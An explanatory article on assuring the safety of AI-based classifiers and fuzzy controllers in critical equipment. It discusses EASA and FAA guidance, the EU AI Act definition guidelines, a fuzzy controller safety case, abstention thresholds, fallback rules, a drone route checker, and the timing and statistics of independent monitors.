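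Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal will at first limit how critical an AI system's function can be. The proposal also rules out learning during operation, so updates have to go through a controlled, documented process. kNN learns only by storing examples, so a detector that automatically stored every confirmed recording would break this rule, even if each addition seemed harmless.

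EASA's conference paper also suggests that AI tools may not need qualification, the approval process for tools, if something else fully and independently verifies their outputs. Full verification is harder than it sounds. A technician who opens every motor that the detector labels "fault" verifies the alarms but not the "healthy" labels, so this check would not catch missed faults, which are the more dangerous error.

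Henry and colleagues describe a more limited kind of acceptance for engine monitoring. An airline can get maintenance credit, meaning that monitoring counts towards its maintenance programme, if its authority accepts that the algorithm is effective and reliable. The credit covers only tasks that don't affect safety. Henry and colleagues also cite a fuzzy system with expert-written rules that monitored an airline's CFM56 engines. This shows that fuzzy diagnosis has been used in practice, but not that an authority accepted it for a safety function.

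The US Federal Aviation Administration published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this phrase but do not mention kNN or fuzzy logic.

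kNN is probably covered, because the guidelines include systems that learn from labelled examples. They exclude systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve, such as always predicting the average. If k equals the number of stored examples, kNN always returns the most common label and so does no more than such a rule. With a small k, its answer depends on the reading, and it can perform far better.

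The guidelines are less clear about hand-written fuzzy rules. They exclude programs that follow fixed human-written rules, but include expert systems that draw conclusions from rules encoded by specialists. One paragraph gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, while another mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, criticised the first published version in February. The final version, from July, states that no automatic determination is possible.

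The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The question may not matter much for most classifiers, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. But it does matter for a classifier used as a safety component, which may count as high-risk.

### A safety case for a fuzzy controller

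A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. In *Safety Relevant Design of a Fuzzy Controller*, Schildt and Kahn outline most of a safety case for a controller of temperature and steam pressure, with sample code from 1998. The outline is a proposal, and they don't report that an authority approved it, but it shows clearly which evidence would support which claim.

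The software consists of an operating system, a standard fuzzy engine and a rule base. The operating system and engine need validation only once, because they stay the same in every product. The rule base needs validation and licensing for each application. The same program runs on three sets of hardware, which protects against hardware failures and electrical interference but not against a wrong rule.

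A separate monitor checks that the program is running and that at least one rule fires. If no rule fires within a set time, the monitor closes a gate between the controller and the process, and the process shuts down. Schildt and Kahn build as much of this protection as possible from simple, passive hardware, which is easier to verify than software.

The three inputs have seven, seven and three labels, which makes 147 combinations. With two outputs, a complete table would have 294 rules. Schildt and Kahn consider a much smaller rule base sufficient and give 86 rules as an example. This would leave many combinations without a rule, which is why the monitor matters here.

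However, the monitor can't detect whether the right rule fires. One rule in the printed list sets the change in heating to "H_Medium", a label the program never defines and presumably a typing error for "N_Medium", a medium reduction. A compiler should catch this mistake. If the rule said "P_Medium" instead, the compiler wouldn't catch the error, because that label is valid, and the heater would turn up instead of down. The monitor wouldn't detect it either, because a rule would still be firing.

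Schildt and Kahn argue that an expert with no knowledge of computing could validate the rules. Such an expert could well notice a heater rule that works backwards. But the expert would also need calculated outputs to judge how the rules combine.

### Refusing to answer

A classifier can refuse to label inputs when it has no good basis for doing so. A kNN detector can refuse when the nearest stored example is too far away. To set the limit, a developer can take 999 ordinary readings that aren't in the store, measure each one's distance to its nearest stored example, and use the tenth-largest distance. A new reading from the same distribution then has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, because its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000.

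Refusing one per cent of ordinary readings may be too many. A detector that takes a reading every minute would refuse about 14 ordinary readings a day, and if each refusal stopped the motor, the owner would soon switch the check off. Requiring three refusals in a row before stopping the motor would reduce false stops to about one every two years if refusals were independent, but they usually aren't, because one cold morning can produce an hour of unusual readings. Waiting for three refusals also delays the response to a real fault.

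This calculation limits false alarms but doesn't show how many dangerous readings the check will catch. The developer has to measure that by testing the check on broken cables, failing sensors and kinds of damage that aren't in the store. Some of these faults will pass. For example, if a vibration sensor comes loose and reads almost zero, its readings may resemble those of a very smooth motor and lie close to stored healthy examples. The check also doesn't catch mislabelled examples in the store, because a reading very close to one counts as familiar.

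For a fuzzy system, a minimum total firing strength usually works better than a minimum for the strongest rule. Suppose a complete rule table has three inputs and multiplies their membership degrees. If each reading is halfway between two labels, eight rules fire with a strength of 0.125 each. A minimum of 0.2 for the strongest rule would reject this ordinary input, while a minimum total of 0.5 would accept it because the strengths add up to 1. If rules are missing from such a table, a total below 0.5 means that the missing rules would have had more than half the weight.

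A separate monitor can also check whether the system is still operating in the conditions its developers planned for. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives these conditions from recorded data and proposes using them in a monitor that warns before the system leaves them. The method is deterministic, so an authority can reproduce the limits. But like the distance check, it covers only measured quantities, so it can't detect that the air has become too damp if nobody recorded the humidity.

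### Output limits and a simple fallback

Some protection works without recognising unusual inputs. A heating controller can limit how much each step changes the temperature, so one bad output does little harm. Many small steps in the wrong direction can still add up, so the temperature itself needs a limit.

A classifier has only a few possible labels, so the limit has to apply to the actions each label is allowed to trigger. For example, the motor detector could be allowed to stop the motor but never to overrule the separate rule that stops it above 11 millimetres per second. A wrong "healthy" label then can't make the motor less safe than it would be with the rule alone.

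When the classifier abstains, a more cautious rule can take over, such as stopping the motor when its vibration exceeds 7 instead of 11. This rule is simple enough to verify completely, but it will also stop some healthy motors that vibrate at 8 or 9.

A fallback can be more sophisticated than a threshold and still be simpler than the system it checks. Bogdiukiewicz, Butler and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Development of Policing Functions for Intelligent Systems*, built one for a program that plans drone routes. Because the planner is complex and changes often, they developed a separate checker in small steps from a formal specification rather than try to prove the planner correct. The checker blocks a new route unless the drone would always keep a minimum distance from every other drone's planned position. Developers can replace the planner without verifying the checker again.

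The checker has to allow for communication delays. After the ground station sends a new route, the drone could be flying either the old route or the new one until its confirmation arrives. The formal model therefore keeps both routes and requires both to be clear of every route that another drone might be flying.

The model doesn't yet cover failed communication, and it places each drone exactly at its planned position. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and runs ten seconds late is 200 metres from that position. If the minimum distance between drones is 150 metres, two can collide even though the checker correctly approved both routes. The checker also can't detect danger from aircraft missing from its records.

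### When protection supports a safety claim

The first condition is that the system has a safe state. Stopping is usually safe for a motor that drives a conveyor belt, but not for one that pumps cooling water through a reactor. A drone can't simply stop either, and blocking a new route leaves it on the old one, which may have become dangerous.

The protection also has to act in time. Suppose a bearing becomes dangerous 60 seconds after its vibration passes the limit. The checker takes a reading every ten seconds and shuts off the motor after three high readings in a row, and the motor takes 15 seconds to stop. In the worst case, the motor stops 45 seconds after the vibration passes the limit, which is soon enough. If the developer requires five high readings to reduce false alarms, the motor can take 65 seconds to stop, which is too long.

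No failure of the classifier should be able to disable the checker. If they share a sensor or a processor, a loose sensor can give both bad readings and a crash can stop both. A temperature switch with its own wiring avoids these problems. An engineer can argue from the physics that a seizing bearing gets hot, but still has to show that it does so soon enough.

Without such a physical argument, the developer has to measure how often the checker catches the classifier's mistakes. Its performance on faults in general isn't enough, because the faults that the classifier misses may also be the hardest for the checker. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the checker catches more than 90 per cent of missed faults, a tester must try it on 29 of them, and it must catch them all. If the classifier misses one failing motor in 1,000, finding 29 missed faults takes about 29,000 tests on failing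 motors.
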